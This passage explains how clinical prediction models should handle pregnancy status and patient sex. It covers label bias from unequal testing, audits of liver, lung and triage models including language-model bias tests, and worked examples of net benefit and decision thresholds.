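In a database of 53,423 admissions to a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012, Carey and colleagues found 74 patients with sepsis and a pregnancy-related diagnosis code, and matched them by age and sex to 370 controls. About 30% of each group died within 90 days. Doctors had given the controls slightly more vasopressor. The model's suggestions differed less between the two groups than the doctors' decisions had, and the model appeared to suggest more vasopressor than doctors had given.

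Carey and colleagues concluded that the model seemed safe and fair for maternal sepsis, but that 74 patients were too few for a firm conclusion. If the model suggested a certain dose for 20% of the control patients, the figure for a group of 74 could fall between about 10% and 30% by chance alone. They also tried to find out whether the model relied on measurements that shift in pregnancy, such as the white cell count. The ranking of features changed so much between ten rebuilt copies of the model that they judged the method useless for this purpose.

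Similar suggestions are reassuring only if pregnant and non-pregnant patients need similar treatment. Carey and colleagues presumed this because doctors disagree about the best treatment. The clinicians they heard from expected vasopressors to work much the same way in pregnancy, and thought colleagues gave pregnant patients less out of fear for the baby or because the ward could not provide the drugs. If that is right, uniform suggestions would correct undertreatment, but if the doctors' caution has a sound medical basis, the model would override it. The rewards cannot show which is true, because they counted only the patient's own organs and survival. Adding pregnancy as an input would not have taught the model about harm to the fetus.

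### Harmful drugs and language models that miss the pregnancy

Pregnancy can also rule out a drug, however high the patient's risk without it. Misoprostol protects the stomachs of people who take anti-inflammatory painkillers, but it causes contractions that can end a wanted pregnancy. A model that recommends it to anyone with a high risk of ulcers would recommend it to some pregnant women. *Condition-Gated Reasoning for Context-Dependent Biomedical Question Answering* (2026) records each medical fact with the condition under which it holds, so that a warning about misoprostol is stored with pregnancy as its condition.

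Language models often state a drug's pregnancy warning but fail to apply it to the patient. The women's health benchmark by Gruber and colleagues includes an emergency patient with severe breathlessness and fluid in the lungs, whose Doppler scan picked up "two heart tones". The second heartbeat implies a fetus, though the question never uses the word "pregnant". It asks which ACE inhibitor to give, but these blood pressure drugs can harm a fetus. A model recommended 1.25 mg of enalaprilat and, in the same answer, listed pregnancy among the reasons to avoid it.

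The 13 models in that benchmark failed about 60% of the time overall. This overstates their general failure rate, because the benchmark includes only questions that some model had already got wrong. When the experts first gave each of their 345 questions to one model, 28% of the answers were wrong.

Models do better when pregnancy is the stated subject. In *Large language models show high clinical safety but differences in completeness*, rheumatologists gave four models similarly high safety ratings for answers about family planning, pregnancy and breastfeeding in women with inflammatory joint disease. A test on smoking is harder to interpret. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots four questions about how to quit, including one about quitting while pregnant. US guidance does not recommend prescription drugs for quitting smoking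 during pregnancy, yet the chatbots named such drugs in 62% to 90% of their answers. Yousefi and colleagues treated these mentions as recommendations, but their automatic scoring counts a drug's name even when the answer warns against taking it.

They then added an instruction not to recommend the drugs to pregnant users. One chatbot almost stopped naming the drugs, while the other five still named them but advised against them. None of the answers in a sample checked by hand recommended a prescription drug. Each of the twelve invented users asked every question, so a quarter of the questions about quitting while pregnant came from someone who claimed to be 68.

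Later visits may not correct an early mistake. *ObGynLongBench* (2026) tested language models on decisions from real pregnancy records, including two consecutive decisions for each of 240 patients. Most models did worse on the second decision when they had got the first one wrong. This may be because some records are harder to read, but a hospital would still see repeated errors for the same patient.

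### How pregnancy status reaches the record

A pregnancy test gives the most direct evidence, but only for the day of the test. It can be negative in the first weeks of pregnancy, and a positive result becomes misleading after a miscarriage or birth. Many people test at home, and those results may never reach the medical record.

Diagnosis codes show that a patient is pregnant only if someone enters them. *Pregnancy-adapted YEARS Algorithm* searched one hospital system's records for pregnant patients who had been tested for a lung clot, and found 67. The radiology department's own database, which recorded the pregnancy status of everyone exposed to radiation, contained seven more, so the search had missed about one patient in ten. Codes can also lump different conditions together. The range that Carey and colleagues used covers childbirth, abortion and the weeks after delivery as well as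 pregnancy.

Insurance claims arrive even later. Mozannar, Utsumi and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Gap in High-Risk Pregnancy Care Using Machine Learning*, worked with Independence Blue Cross, an insurer in Philadelphia whose nurses phone members with high-risk pregnancies. The nurses complained that many of the women on their lists were no longer pregnant. Insurers often pay for pregnancy care as a package, so few separate claims appear during the pregnancy. The team trained a model to infer pregnancy from other claims, such as laboratory tests and visits to specialists, and combined it with the usual pregnancy codes.

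The gain was small. Among members with complications, the model detected 3.54% of pregnancies earlier than the codes did. In that group, it detected pregnancy an average of 54 days after the estimated start, instead of 76. Across all members the average gain was one day, which could be due to chance. The model also flagged 5.58% of members who were not pregnant. If an insurer ran it on 1,000 women of whom 40 were pregnant, it would wrongly flag about 54, so more than half of the flags would be false. The team's data hides this problem because most of the women in it had been pregnant. The misleading signals included urine tests and gynaecologist visits, which women also have for fertility or menstrual problems.

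Asking the patient is quicker, but patients leave things out. *MATRI* (2026), an Indian maternal health assistant that runs on WhatsApp, receives short questions that often omit the stage of pregnancy, so its designers made it cautious and quick to refer women to care. Many chatbots do not ask. The physicians in *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* counted it as a fault when a chatbot failed to ask about the patient's history. For example, one answer about "period bleeding" assumed the patient was young and never checked whether she had been through menopause. A chatbot can also wrongly guess that a user is pregnant, as a writer reported in Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT Health told me I'm pregnant (I'm not)*.

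Software should store "unknown" as a separate value for pregnancy status. If a blank means "not pregnant", the model will treat women who have not yet found out they are pregnant as if they were known not to be. Published evaluations can miss this error. For example, *Preemptive anticoagulation during antenatal pulmonary embolism diagnostics in a community setting* excluded patients who were not known to be pregnant when they were tested. "Recently pregnant" also needs its own value, since D-dimer takes four to six weeks to fall after birth and the risk of clots is high during that time.

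### Thin evidence and private information

Around 1960, thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took for nausea, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. The disaster led researchers to exclude pregnant women from most drug trials, as *Accuracy and Safety of ChatGPT-3.5 in Assessing Over-the-Counter Medication Use During Pregnancy* recounts. As a result, doctors know little about the effects of many drugs during pregnancy, and model developers have little evidence to work from. *mamabench and mamaretrieval* (Ren, 2026) notes that the question sets used to test medical language models rarely cover what a midwife would ask.

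Like an extra sex category, an input for pregnancy does little good without enough pregnant patients in the data. A common rule of thumb is that checking a model takes at least 100 patients with the outcome. If 2% of pregnant women have acute kidney injury, a developer would need records of about 5,000 pregnancies.

A record of pregnancy can also expose the patient to harm outside the clinic. Many states have banned abortion since the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to it in 2022. A record that shows a pregnancy at eight weeks and none at twelve could reflect either a miscarriage or an abortion, but an investigator may want it anyway. A 2024 federal rule restricted the release of medical records for investigations into lawful reproductive care, but a court in Texas struck it down in June 2025. Inferring a pregnancy adds another risk, because the patient has not chosen to tell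 anyone. If an insurer's model guesses wrong, a nurse could call a woman who is having fertility treatment about a pregnancy she does not have.

Fear of exposure also makes pregnancy data less accurate. *Trust, Safety, and Accuracy* (2026) reports that many women in India hesitate to discuss pregnancy with doctors because of stigma or worries about privacy. A woman who expects her answer to be shared may deny that she is pregnant, and the model will then treat her as not pregnant.

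### Choosing an input, a separate model, an exclusion or a prompt

The developer should first work out the right recommendation for the same patient if she were pregnant and if she were not, using pregnancy-specific limits and drug guidance. If the recommendation never changes, as with a program that looks for fractures on an existing wrist X-ray, the model doesn't need to know pregnancy status, and collecting it would add only privacy risk. If the recommendation does change for some patients, whether to include pregnancy status depends on how much difference pregnancy makes and how good the data are.

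| Situation | Choice | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy shifts a few inputs in a known way, and the data include enough pregnant patients with reliable dates | Add pregnancy status and week as inputs | A creatinine alert with limits for each stage |
| Pregnancy changes many inputs or the decision itself, and enough data exist | Build a separate model | The pregnancy-adapted YEARS rule |
| There are too few pregnant patients to fit or check a model | Exclude them and send the clinician to a named alternative | The dosing policy tested on 74 patients |
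| Status is unknown and would change the recommendation | Ask the clinician before showing a recommendation | An ACE inhibitor for a 31-year-old with a blank field |

A separate model for pregnant patients isn't automatically better. Bashir, Salad and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence for predicting and preventing adverse pregnancy outcomes*, found AUCs from about 0.73 to 0.97 for models built for pregnancy, but few had been tested on patients from other hospitals. Excluding pregnant patients from a general model also has a drawback, because a hospital without an obstetrician on site may have nothing to use instead. A clinician there may be better off with a general sepsis score and a plain warning about its limits.

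Whichever option the developer chooses for the rest of the model, a fixed rule should block it from recommending drugs that are hazardous in pregnancy, because a model learns only from the outcomes in its training data, and these often don't include outcomes for the fetus.

The prompt complements the other options, because software cannot exclude pregnant patients or apply pregnancy-specific limits without each patient's pregnancy status. It should appear only when the answer would change the recommendation, so that it doesn't add to the alerts that clinicians ignore. It should cover everyone who could be pregnant, based on age and organs rather than recorded sex, and it should accept "unknown" as an answer and offer a test. Discarding the answer after the calculation protects the patient but prevents the hospital from checking later how the tool performed in pregnancy. Where the hospital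 needs that check, it should ask patients' permission to keep the answer.

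## Separating differences in disease from differences in care

A model with the right inputs can still learn something false if the outcomes in its training data are wrong. For example, outdated baselines hide kidney injuries in pregnant women. The same error can occur with sex on a larger scale, because the outcome in most medical records is a diagnosis, and a disease is diagnosed only if somebody looks for it. A sex-aware model may therefore learn how doctors treated women instead of how ill the women were. This is the strongest argument against using sex, and it applies even when the sex data are accurate.

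### How missed diagnoses become a lower predicted risk

Label bias is a systematic difference between patients' recorded outcomes and their true conditions that varies by group. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men come to a hospital with the same kind of chest pain, and 100 people in each group have coronary heart disease. A scan always detects the disease, but doctors scan 90 of the ill men and only 60 of the ill women because they more often attribute women's pain to anxiety. The hospital therefore records a diagnosis of heart disease for 9% of the men and 6% of the women.

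A developer trains a sex-aware model on these records and counts everyone without a diagnosis as healthy. For this kind of pain, the model predicts a risk of 9% for a man and 6% for a woman, although the true risk is 10% for both. The hospital starts scanning anyone whose predicted risk is at least 8%. Every man now gets a scan, and the doctors find all 100 cases. A woman gets a scan only if a doctor overrules the model. If doctors do that for half the women, they find about 50 cases. In the next set of records, 10% of men and 5% of women are diagnosed with heart disease, and a model retrained on those records will predict an even lower risk for women.

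The usual checks don't reveal the mistake. When the hospital tests the first model against its records, 6% of the women have a diagnosis, so the model looks perfectly calibrated for each sex. Net benefit, which counts true positives, would have the same error.

Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, use the term "disparate censorship" for differences in testing rates that bias labels in this way. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) puts the problem in one line. Let Y be the patient's true condition, and let T be 1 if a doctor tested the patient and 0 otherwise. The recorded label is then Y × T, which is 0 for every healthy patient and also for every ill patient whom nobody tested. For patients of sex A with the same symptoms x, it follows that:

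P(recorded diagnosis | x, A) = P(Y = 1 | x, A) × P(T = 1 | Y = 1, x, A).

The recorded risk is the true risk multiplied by the share of ill patients whom doctors test. In the invented hospital, the recorded risk is 0.10 × 0.9 = 0.09 for men and 0.10 × 0.6 = 0.06 for women.

Medical records give a developer the rate of diagnosed disease, but not the true rate or the share of cases that doctors find. In the Maccabi records, women had half the men's rate of diagnosed coronary heart disease. That could be the true ratio, with doctors finding cases equally well in both sexes. The true rates could also be equal, with doctors finding cases in women half as often as in men. Or women could have three quarters of the men's true rate, with doctors finding their cases two thirds as often. All three would produce the same ratio of diagnosed disease. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*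 (Jones and Glocker, 2025) argues more generally that opposing causal accounts can fit any dataset equally well, so every method of removing bias relies on assumptions from outside the data.

They also tested when label bias reduces accuracy. In several public collections of medical images, they randomly relabelled as healthy a quarter of the ill patients in one group (women, in the experiments on sex). They trained ten models on the altered labels and ten on the originals, then tested them all on correct labels. Accuracy for the mislabelled group fell further the more easily the group could be identified from the images. Sex can be identified almost perfectly from chest X-rays (an AUC of 0.98 or above) but poorly from photographs of the retina (0.64), and for the retinal photographs the altered labels caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy. A model that cannot tell women from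 men applies to both what it learned mostly from correctly labelled patients.

### How often doctors treat women and men differently

Unequal care is common enough for the invented hospital to be realistic. Veenhuizen and O'Malley (2026), in *Measured treatment differences between sexes and genders*, collected 41 papers from 2018 to 2023 that measured the care patients received. Thirty-eight were retrospective case series, which use patients' past records, and 33 of those found a statistically significant difference between the sexes. Of the 29 that adjusted for several other factors, 25 found a significant difference. Women with heart disease were less likely than men to have an invasive procedure, and women treated with drugs were less likely to get the recommended ones. In a Swedish study of heart attacks, the time between first symptom and heart tracing was longer for women than for men.

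A difference in treatment does not by itself prove bias. The odds of being referred for deep brain stimulation, an implant that eases symptoms, were about half as high for women with Parkinson's disease as for men. Among referred patients, women had the operation about as often as men, and among those who did not have it, women were more likely to have declined it. In another study, women with dementia were more likely than men to receive drugs for it. Few of the papers mentioned whether guidelines recommend different treatment by sex, and Veenhuizen and O'Malley could not determine whether unfairness explained the differences. Journals may also be more likely to publish studies that find a difference, which would inflate the 33 out of 38.

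Treating both sexes alike can also cause harm. One of the 41 papers found that anaesthetists gave women breathing tubes that were, on average, too large for their height.

### Audits of liver and lung models

Many published models use the Indian Liver Patient Dataset, a public collection of 583 records, 416 of them from people with liver disease and only 142 from women. Earlier work on the dataset had not compared results by sex, so researchers rebuilt four common types of model, 100 times each, and made that comparison. Overall accuracy was between 71% and 79%, in line with the published figures. All four types missed a larger share of the ill women than of the ill men. The gap ranged from about 3 to 24 percentage points and was widest for random forests and logistic regression, the two types with the best reputation on this dataset.

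The team then balanced the training data by adding artificial records for women and for healthy patients. Accuracy rose for all four types. But when the team also cut the inputs to the five most useful, the models still missed women more often than men, by 10 to 23 points, so a shortage of women in the data does not fully explain the gap. Biology may be part of it. Two liver enzymes tracked the disease more closely in women, and the blood protein albumin tracked it more closely in men, so a single rule may suit one sex better. Label bias may also contribute, but the audit cannot show how much because it counts misses only among women whom doctors had diagnosed.

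Models can also perform worse for men. *Fairness Evaluation of Risk Estimation Models for Lung Cancer Screening* (Gaur, Vitale and colleagues, 2025) audited three models on 5,911 scans from a US screening trial. One of them, Sybil, estimates lung cancer risk from a whole chest scan. Its AUC was 0.88 for women and 0.81 for men. At a threshold where it wrongly flagged 10% of people without cancer, it detected 66% of cancers in women and 53% in men.

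Gaur and colleagues then looked for confounders, factors that differ between the sexes and could explain the gap. They took the ten factors that differed most, split the participants by each one, and checked whether the gap disappeared in both halves. For example, 34% of the men and 13% of the women had worked without a mask in a job hazardous to the lungs. Among these people Sybil did equally well for both sexes, with an AUC of 0.79. Among everyone else it did better for women, 0.89 against 0.82, so working without a mask could not explain the gap. Height was the only one of the ten factors that might explain it. Within each height group the gap shrank to about 0.04 and was no longer statistically significant.

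They judged the gap unfair because height has no strong link with lung cancer and so doesn't justify it. They suspect that Sybil takes a shortcut, since earlier work had shown that it can infer a person's sex, height and weight from the scan. A second model, which receives only a small block of the image around each suspicious spot, had an AUC of 0.89 for both sexes, which fits this idea. But the height result is weak evidence. Only 6% of the women were taller than 68 inches, which is about 150 scans and perhaps 15 cancers, and a real gap could easily fail to reach significance in a group that small.

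### Language models and the sex of the patient

Researchers can test a language model directly by changing only the patient's sex in a case. Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning*, wrote 50 cases across 44 specialties in which sex should not affect the initial diagnosis, and gave them to four older models, ten times each. When the case left out sex and the model had to guess, all four picked female for every psychiatry case and male for every cardiology case. The researchers then asked the models for the five most likely diagnoses for male and female versions of each case. At a medium randomness setting, the two lists contained different diagnoses in 58% to 78% of pairs.

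Those percentages probably overstate the effect of sex. Tsintsiper and colleagues do not report how often two lists for the *same* sex differed. The overlap between the male and female lists fell when they increased the randomness, for one model from 0.76 to 0.50 on a scale where 1 means identical. Their measures also don't show whether either list was wrong.

In a larger test, *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) had five models rate the urgency of 9,368 emergency visits to a Boston hospital on a scale of 1 to 5. The models also rated a copy of nearly every visit with the patient's sex and first name swapped. Repeating an identical case changed the rating about 0.4% of the time, while the swap changed it in 9.9% to 43.8% of cases, depending on the model. The direction also varied by model. When the ratings differed, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the woman the less urgent rating about twice as often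 as the man, and Gemini-3-Flash did so 1.34 times as often. Two models were close to even, and the model that changed its ratings most gave the man the less urgent rating slightly more often.

Other tests come closer to the invented hospital's error. According to *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms*, GPT-4o was less accurate for women than for men in 16% of sampled heart cases and more accurate in 6%. For several heart conditions, it ranked anxiety or panic disorder higher for women than for men with identical symptoms. The differences in ranking were modest, and the researchers did not measure delays in care. *Sex and gender in digital mental health* describes an experiment that changed only the gendered words in 617 real care records. Google's Gemma model summarised the men's records in objective terms such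 as fracture risk, but described the same facts about women as emotional sensitivity and anxiety. Meta's Llama 3 did not do this, so a hospital has to test the particular model it plans to use.

### Using an outcome that does not depend on who was tested

The most direct way to separate differences in disease from differences in care is to find an outcome recorded for everyone, whether or not a doctor suspected anything. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* lists questions to ask about a label first, including who got tested, who got referred, and which groups are more likely to have missing or wrong codes.

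The lung screening trial comes close to the ideal, because its protocol scanned every participant in the group every year. In the audited scans, the cancer rate was about 10% for both sexes, although the women had smoked less. Perhaps women have a higher risk for the same amount of smoking. A third model in the audit, which doctors use to assess spots on lung scans, is consistent with this. Its developers fitted it to a separate Canadian screening study, and it estimates that a woman's odds of cancer are about 1.8 times those of a man with the same other inputs. Scanning everyone in the trial doesn't correct for who joined it, though. The trial took only people who had smoked at least the equivalent of a pack a day for 30 years, and women are less likely to have smoked that much.

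Death is another outcome that registries record for nearly everyone, but it depends on treatment as well as disease. If doctors undertreat women, women will die more often than men with equally severe illness, and a model trained on deaths will overestimate how severe the disease is in women.

Outcomes that require follow-up raise a different problem, since some patients are hard to reach. In *Systematic Bias in Clinical Decision Instrument Development*, Obra, Singh and colleagues examined 690 tools on MDCalc and found that 177 had such an outcome, 70 of which relied at least partly on phone calls or visits. The developers of one rule for deciding who needs a head scan after an injury left out anyone they could not contact.

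Hospital admission doesn't measure disease independently of care, because doctors decide whom to admit. Young and Matthews checked DeepSeek's urgency ratings against admissions and found them almost equally well calibrated for women and men, although the same model had favoured men two to one when only the patient's sex and name changed.

A cheaper option is to train only on patients who had the test. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* warns that this may not correct the bias. The approach works if the records contain everything that led doctors to order the test. If doctors scan a woman only when she looks very unwell but don't record how she looks, the scanned women will be sicker than their records suggest.

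### Comparing women and men at equal severity

If doctors treat women less than equally ill men, milder disease cannot explain the difference. Most of the adjusted studies in the review by Veenhuizen and O'Malley suggest that doctors do treat women less. In two of them, women's odds of having a blocked heart artery opened were 0.60 and 0.69 times those of comparable men.

The result depends on how accurately severity is measured. Thirteen of the 38 record studies did not describe the patients' other illnesses, which often determine whether surgery is safe. The same measurement can also indicate different severity in women and men. For example, a given creatinine level indicates worse kidney function in a woman than in a man, so a study that matched patients on creatinine would compare women with men who have better kidney function.

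Matching can hide unequal care as well. If doctors take a year longer to diagnose women, and the disease advances in the meantime, a study that compares women and men at the same stage will find equal treatment and miss the delay. It also leaves out patients who were never diagnosed.

### Looking for a physical mechanism

Sometimes we know from biology how large the true difference between the sexes should be. For example, familial hypercholesterolaemia is an inherited disorder that causes very high cholesterol from birth. About one person in 311 has it, and *Sex differences in treatment of familial hypercholesterolaemia* notes that it affects both sexes equally because of the way it is inherited. If a hospital's records show many fewer women than men with the disorder, the hospital is probably missing cases in women. *Sex-Based Disparities in Index Cases of Familial Hypercholesterolemia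 in Vietnam* cites evidence that women are 10% less likely than men to receive the diagnosis even after a heart attack or stroke.

Women with the disorder also get less treatment. *Lipid Lowering Therapy Utilization and Lipid Goal Attainment in Women* reports a pooled analysis of more than 129,000 patients, in which women's odds of receiving cholesterol-lowering drugs were 0.74 times men's. Genetics cannot explain why. The paper on Vietnam attributes the undertreatment mainly to concerns about pregnancy. These are a legitimate reason for some women to stop the drugs, but the same gap among women past menopause would be much harder to justify.

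For most diseases, a mechanism shows that a difference is possible but not how large it is, and a plausible mechanism is easy to propose after the fact. A real mechanism can also mislead. Idiopathic intracranial hypertension, a build-up of pressure around the brain, occurs mostly in young women. According to *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* (2026), a language model given the same neurological symptoms suggested this condition for young women and then treated their cases as less urgent. The suggestion was sound, but the condition can cause blindness, so it did not justify the lower urgency.

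### Checking other hospitals and other years

A sex gap that shrinks quickly, or exists in one country and not in another, is probably due in good part to differences in care, because medical habits can change within a decade while genes and hormones change slowly. *Trends and incidence rates of neurodevelopmental disorders in Danish children and adolescents* reports 14 new diagnoses of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) per 10,000 boys and 3 per 10,000 girls in 2000. In 2024 the rates were 114 and 105. A model trained on the records from 2000 would have rated a boy's risk at nearly five times a girl's. The link between female sex and stroke has also changed, as a later section explains.

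Differences between the sexes can also vary by place. Obra and colleagues note that irritable bowel syndrome is more common in women in Western countries but about equally common in both sexes in Asia, so a score developed in one region may mislead in the other. Sybil's advantage for women may also be specific to one sample, since Gaur and colleagues note that two earlier evaluations, one on other scans from the same trial and one on scans from two American hospitals, found no difference between the sexes. Models that rely on sex are especially likely to fail in new settings. In *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models*, researchers trained image classifiers on data in which the disease was unrealistically common in one sex. The classifiers learned to rely on signs of sex instead of signs of disease, which leads to errors wherever the real proportions differ from those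 in the training data.

When diagnosis rates change over time, the labels are unstable, but the change doesn't show which year's labels were right. Autism is especially hard to interpret. *Changes in the profile of adults diagnosed as autistic since 2010* (Sadik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2026) found that new diagnoses in adults were more common in men than in women in 2010, in both the UK and Sweden. By 2023 the UK had 10.2 new diagnoses a year per 10,000 women and 6.7 per 10,000 men. Doctors may have become better at recognising autism in women, or may now apply the diagnosis more broadly, and Sadik and colleagues cannot tell which. *Is Oxidative Stress a Shared Mechanism Linking Autism Regression, Late Diagnosis* proposes a biological reason for later diagnosis in girls, but notes that missed diagnoses would explain the narrowing sex ratio in Swedish records equally well. In BMJ Group's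 *Study raises questions around why female individuals are diagnosed later than males* (2026), a commentator warns that undiagnosed autistic women are likely to receive psychiatric diagnoses instead. A model trained on those diagnoses could underestimate autism in women and overestimate mood disorders.

A stable sex difference can still come from care. Familial hypercholesterolaemia is equally common in both sexes, but the treatment gap between them was similar in every world region studied and did not narrow over time. Changes in a sex difference do not always come from care, because habits such as smoking alter the true rates of disease.

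### When the gap stays unexplained

A developer often has the records of only one hospital and can't run all these tests. The developer can still use the equation for recorded risk to calculate how many cases doctors would have to miss before the recommendation changed. In the invented hospital, the records put a woman's risk at 6%, which is right if doctors found every ill woman. If they found only 60% of them, the true figure is 10%. Both figures are above the 5% threshold, so she should have a scan, and the dispute about bias doesn't affect her care.

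With a threshold of 8%, the answer depends on whether doctors find at least three in four of the ill women, since 6 divided by 0.75 is 8. The hospital could investigate this by scanning a random 300 women with this kind of chest pain, whatever their doctors suspected. It would expect about 18 cases if the true risk is 6% and about 30 if it is 10%, usually enough of a difference to tell the two apart. Until then, the model should not use the lower figure to deny women the scan.

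## Measuring what sex adds to a model's decisions

Once a developer trusts the recorded outcomes, the next task is to measure how much including sex as a predictor improves the decisions a model supports. Better predictions do not always lead to better decisions, because a more accurate risk estimate changes a patient's care only if it moves the patient across the decision threshold.

### Fitting and comparing two models

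The developer fits a sex-aware model and a sex-blind model to the same records, using the same method and the same other inputs. The sex-blind model needs its own fit because deleting the sex term from a finished formula leaves weights that were estimated with that term included. Both models then predict risks for a test set of patients whose records were not used in the fitting. The developer checks calibration separately for women and men, counts the patients whose decisions differ between the models, and works out which set of decisions does more good.

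A single calibration check on all patients can miss errors that differ by sex. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* examined a model in use at a large healthcare system. The model overestimated risk for both sexes, but more for women. The published figures imply that when it predicted a 50% risk, the true risk was about 18% for women and 29% for men. After the researchers adjusted its output to match the observed rates, the average error disappeared for men and almost disappeared for women.

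The count of changed decisions should be split by sex and by direction. If ten women gain a test and ten men lose one, the total number of tests stays the same, but the model has changed the care of 20 people.

Net benefit puts the good and the harm of those decisions on one scale. A clinician who sets the threshold at 5% accepts 19 unnecessary tests for each case found, so one unnecessary test counts for 1/19 of a case. In general, with t for the threshold and N for the number of patients:

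Net benefit = (true positives − false positives × t / (1 − t)) / N.

Developers often compare AUCs, but these ignore the threshold that clinicians use. *Sex inequalities in cardiovascular risk prediction* followed about 304,000 healthy British adults for a median of 12 years and predicted heart disease separately in men and women. The models ranked participants about equally well in both sexes, with scores of 0.67 to 0.71 in men and 0.69 to 0.72 in women. But at the American treatment threshold of 7.5% risk, they detected 65% to 68% of the men who became ill and 24% to 33% of the women. Heart disease was about half as common in the women, so fewer of them reached the threshold.

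### A worked example with 1,000 patients

Suppose 500 women have a 6% risk of some condition, 500 men have a 3% risk, and the two groups are otherwise alike. Thirty of the women and 15 of the men have the condition. The sex-aware model predicts 6% for each woman and 3% for each man. The sex-blind model has no information that distinguishes the patients, so it predicts 4.5% for everyone. This matches the overall rate of 45 in 1,000, but it is too low for women and too high for men.

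With a threshold of 5%, the sex-blind model tests nobody, so its net benefit is zero. The sex-aware model tests all the women, finding 30 cases and causing 470 unnecessary tests. At this threshold, 19 unnecessary tests offset the benefit of finding one case, so the model's net benefit is (30 − 470 × 0.05 / 0.95) / 1,000, or about 5.3 per 1,000 people. Using sex is worth as much here as finding 5.3 more cases per 1,000 people with no unnecessary tests.

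The result depends heavily on the threshold:

| Threshold | Sex-blind model tests | Sex-aware model tests | Net benefit per 1,000, sex-blind | Net benefit per 1,000, sex-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Everyone | Everyone | 25.5 | 25.5 |
| 4% | Everyone | Women | 5.2 | 10.4 |
| 5% | Nobody | Women | 0 | 5.3 |
| 7% | Nobody | Nobody | 0 | 0 |

At thresholds of 2% and 7%, the sex-aware and sex-blind models make identical decisions, so sex adds nothing. It helps only at thresholds between 3% and 6%, the true risks of the two groups. The AUC is the same in every row of the table, 0.59 for the sex-aware model and 0.50 for the sex-blind one, so it cannot show whether sex matters for a particular decision.

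The threshold also determines who gains. At 5%, women gain, because the sex-aware model finds 30 cases among them that the sex-blind model misses. At 4%, the gain goes mostly to healthy men. The sex-blind model tests everyone at that threshold, while the sex-aware model spares 485 healthy men a test and misses the 15 men who are ill. Net benefit is still higher for the sex-aware model, because a 4% threshold allows only 24 unnecessary tests per case found, and testing the men would take 32. If missing those 15 cases is unacceptable, that is a reason to choose a lower threshold, at which either model would have the men tested.

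In practice the developer has to estimate the true risks. If 30 of 500 women in a sample are ill, the true risk for such women could plausibly be from about 4% to 8%, so this sample cannot establish that their risk is above the 5% threshold.

### Why an informative variable should not make decisions worse

Manski (2022), in *Patient-centered appraisal of race-free clinical risk assessment*, argues that leaving out a variable that helps predict illness can never improve the best available decisions. The paper is about race, but the argument applies to any recorded patient characteristic.

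The invented patients show why. Let the value of testing someone with risk r be r − t, which is zero for a patient exactly at the threshold, and let the value of not testing be zero. The clinician picks whichever is larger. With a threshold of 5%:

Without sex: max(0, 4.5% − 5%) = 0.

With sex: ½ × max(0, 6% − 5%) + ½ × max(0, 3% − 5%) = 0.5%.

The 0.5% is 5 per 1,000 people, and dividing by 0.95 (1 − t) converts it to the net benefit of 5.3. The second line is never smaller than the first, whatever the risks and the threshold, because a clinician who knows a patient's sex can always ignore it and make the same choice for everyone. If the best choice is the same for both sexes, the two lines are equal.

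Manski's proof depends on several assumptions:

- The predicted risks are accurate for each combination of characteristics. Label bias breaks this assumption, and so does a formula too simple to fit the data.
- One patient's care does not affect another's. This is often realistic for diseases that are not infectious, but it fails when patients compete for a scarce treatment.
- Clinicians choose what is best for each group of similar patients, with the aim of maximising total wellbeing.

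Manski also rejects the idea that a variable must cause the disease before a model may use it. Doctors ask whether a woman's mother or sister had breast cancer without knowing how much of the family pattern comes from genes or a shared environment. The answer improves the prediction either way. On this view, a model may use sex without a biological explanation of its link to the disease.

In *Sex in the medical machine*, Ichikawa and Boulicault examined three algorithmic approaches that split patients by sex. They argue that readers tend to take sex for a biological cause and overlook social causes, even when the model's designers meant sex only as a predictor. This doesn't contradict the proof, which covers only the decision about the patient at hand. The harm would come later, for example if researchers stopped looking for a cause that could be removed. That risk is a reason for developers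 to state what sex stands in for.

Manski accepts that the use of race offends some patients and calls their fear of misuse understandable, but argues that these concerns should not stop efforts to make predictions more accurate. In Manski's view, anyone who wants to exclude race has to explain why the social benefit outweighs the harm to care. Manski and two co-authors later extended the argument in *Using Measures of Race to Make Clinical Predictions* to a setting in which society can also act on the underlying causes of disease, and reached the same basic conclusions.

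### How large the gain is: evidence from race

Manski's proof gives the direction of the effect but not its size. The best evidence on size comes from research on race, which American medicine has been removing from its risk models. Laboratories have largely replaced a kidney function equation that included race. For heart disease, the PREVENT equations leave race out but still have separate versions for women and men. They have been the norm since March 2026, according to a doctor's essay in Undark, *Medicine’s Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026).

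*Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2023) compared models with and without race on survey data from about 18,000 American adults. The model without race was badly calibrated. Among Asian patients with a predicted risk of 1%, about 2% had diabetes. Adding family history, income and eight other inputs did not fix this, but adding race largely did.

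The better predictions changed few decisions. At a screening threshold of 1.5%, the two models led to the same decision for 84% of Asian patients and for 93% to 97% of patients in the other groups. If screening one person costs $100 in money and inconvenience, using race was worth about $1.50 per person on average and nearly $8 per Asian patient.

The gain is small partly because the threshold is the risk at which the benefits and drawbacks of screening balance exactly, so a patient close to it loses little from the wrong decision. A patient far from it would lose a lot, but the two models rarely lead to different decisions for such patients.

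The same team found this pattern in three more diseases. In *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025) took established models that use race, assumed they were accurate, and averaged race out to get versions without it.

| Decision | Threshold | Same decision with and without race | Net benefit without race, per 10,000 | Gain from adding race, per 10,000 |
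|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statins to prevent heart disease | 7.5% | 98% | 388 | 2.0 |
| Drugs to prevent breast cancer | 1.67% | 97% | 11 | 0.49 |
| Scans for lung cancer | 2% | 95% | 158 | 1.76 |

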